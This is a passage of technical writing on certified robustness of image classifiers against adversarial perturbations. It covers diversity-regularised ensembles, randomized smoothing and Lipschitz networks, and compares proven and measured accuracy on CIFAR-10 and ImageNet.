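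‖ḡ‖ ≤ d̄/r − βr

It can be safe only if

‖ḡ‖ ≤ d̄/r + βr

Diverse members have a small ‖ḡ‖ because their gradients partly cancel. For the three perpendicular linear members, ‖ḡ‖ is 0.58, d̄ is 0.9 and β is 0, so both conditions give the limit of 1.56 found earlier. If β were 0.05, the ensemble would be safe up to 1.39 and unsafe beyond 1.86, and the conditions would not decide the range in between.

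Ordinary networks have a very large β. Smoothing the members' probabilities limits β to 2/σ², which is still 8 when σ = 0.5. Since d̄ cannot exceed 1, the first condition then fails at any distance above 0.35. Estimating ḡ accurately would also take too many samples. Yang and colleagues therefore used the theorem only to design a training method and computed their certificates with the smoothing formula.

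Their method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), adds this term to the training objective for each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly:

ρ₁ · ‖∇dᵢ + ∇dⱼ‖ − ρ₂ · (dᵢ + dⱼ)

Here dᵢ is member i's lead over its own second choice, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the strength of the two parts. The first part favours gradients that are short or point in opposite directions, and the second favours large leads. Training with adapted versions of the older diversity methods ADP and GAL gave certified accuracy 6 to 10 points lower at large distances.

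The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each system classified correctly with a certificate for the given ℓ₂ distance. All the members also had adversarial training.

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Average of three | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| Average of three, with DRT | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

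Averaging alone added at most 3.4 points, and DRT added up to another 6.1. On ImageNet, DRT lowered the ensemble's accuracy without an attack from 55.2% to 49.8% and raised certified accuracy at a distance of 3.0 only slightly, from 22.0% to 23.2%. It lowered certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5, so it helps only if the attacker can make fairly large changes.

### Measured and proven accuracy

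Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, but researchers can measure the model's accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about it. If the measurement is sound, accuracy will be at least that high after any leak, because knowing less cannot help the attacker. This lower bound is weaker than a certificate because a better attack can reduce it, as happened with ADP.

The strongest certificates against ℓ₂ changes currently come from smoothing and from Lipschitz networks, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The design of a Lipschitz network limits how far its scores can move when the input moves. If the list of scores moves at most L times as far as the input, no ℓ₂ change shorter than

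lead / (L√2)

can alter the answer. With L = 1, a lead of 0.6 is enough for a safe distance of 0.42. Computing this takes a single pass through the network, and the result is certain, whereas smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image and has a small chance of being wrong.

The next table compares the best AutoAttack results in the public rankings and the literature with recent certificates from Lipschitz networks. The CIFAR-10 AutoAttack results come from Bunzel, the ImageNet result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the certificates from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). All figures are for single models whose parameters the attacker knows.

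| Dataset | Budget | Evidence | Year of model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 2024 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 2024 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.14 | Proof | 2026 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.42 | Proof | 2026 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 2024 | 83.9 | 71.0 |
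| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 0.14 | Proof | 2026 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 1.0 | Proof | 2026 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, which covers the public RobustBench ranking, reached only 62.1%. Wang and colleagues did better by training a very large vision transformer on about five billion low-resolution samples, mostly web images, and then refining it at higher resolution.

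On CIFAR-10, the proven accuracy at an ℓ₂ distance of 0.42 is more than 30 points below the measured accuracy at the slightly larger distance of 0.5. This gap is partly due to safe images that nobody can prove safe and partly due to real differences between the models. At a distance of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing is still well ahead of Lipschitz networks. The DRT ensemble of Yang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 44.4% in 2021, about twice that of the Lipschitz network from Hu and colleagues.

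### The price of a proof

The safe distances are small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74, four times the 0.42 in the table. Converted to the ℓ∞ norm, a safe distance of 0.42 covers changes of just under 2/255 per value. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a safe distance of 1.0 covers 0.66/255 per value, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Smoothing achieves the best certified results against ℓ∞ changes through the same kind of conversion.

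Robust models also make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel found that adversarially trained models lose an average of 4 to 14 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset and norm, compared with ordinary networks of the same design. The loss is larger for certified ImageNet models. The one in the table with a safe distance of 0.14 has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, while the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%.

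Computation is another obstacle. An ensemble with three members that needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image takes 30,000 passes to certify one answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification almost ten times faster, but it approximates the network by a linear function near each image, so its certified figures may be closer to estimates than to proofs. Lipschitz networks avoid the repeated passes but restrict the choice of architecture. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

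Even a perfect certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. This is still useful once a system is running, when the owner sees only a possibly altered image. If the safe distance around that image is at least ε, the original must lie within it and would have received the same answer, so the attacker did not change the answer.

### Why hidden parameters come without a proof

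No comparable guarantee exists for defences that rely on hidden members, secret keys or shielded layers. Successful changes usually do exist for such systems, and the defender hopes that the attacker won't find them. A proof would need an upper limit on

max over δ of P(the system is wrong on x + δ, given what the attacker knows)

where the probability covers all the hidden parameters that are consistent with the attacker's knowledge. Smoothing provides a limit of this kind because its only random part is Gaussian noise, which has a simple formula. The result of training a network has no such formula. A defender can train many networks and test one change on all of them, but that leaves out every other change. An attacker has an easier task, since a single change that works on most substitutes is likely to be enough.

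The limit would also rise as the attacker learns more, because each stolen member and each answer from the live system rules out some possible values of the hidden parameters. A proof for a system with two known members would therefore not cover the same system after a third leak or a million queries.

Encryption has a similar weakness, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Cryptographers therefore rely on problems that experts have tried and failed for decades to solve efficiently. Fooling a classifier that has a secret key is not known to be this hard, and attacks using Square Attack and bypass layers have succeeded without the key.

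Hidden parameters can still add protection when too few members are certified to guarantee the vote. Suppose four of nine voting members have certificates for an image, and the attacker knows the parameters of three of the other five. To win the vote, the attacker has to make all five uncertified members choose the same wrong class, including the two whose parameters are hidden. If those parameters leak as well, the four certificates remain valid, but they guarantee only four votes, one short of a majority.
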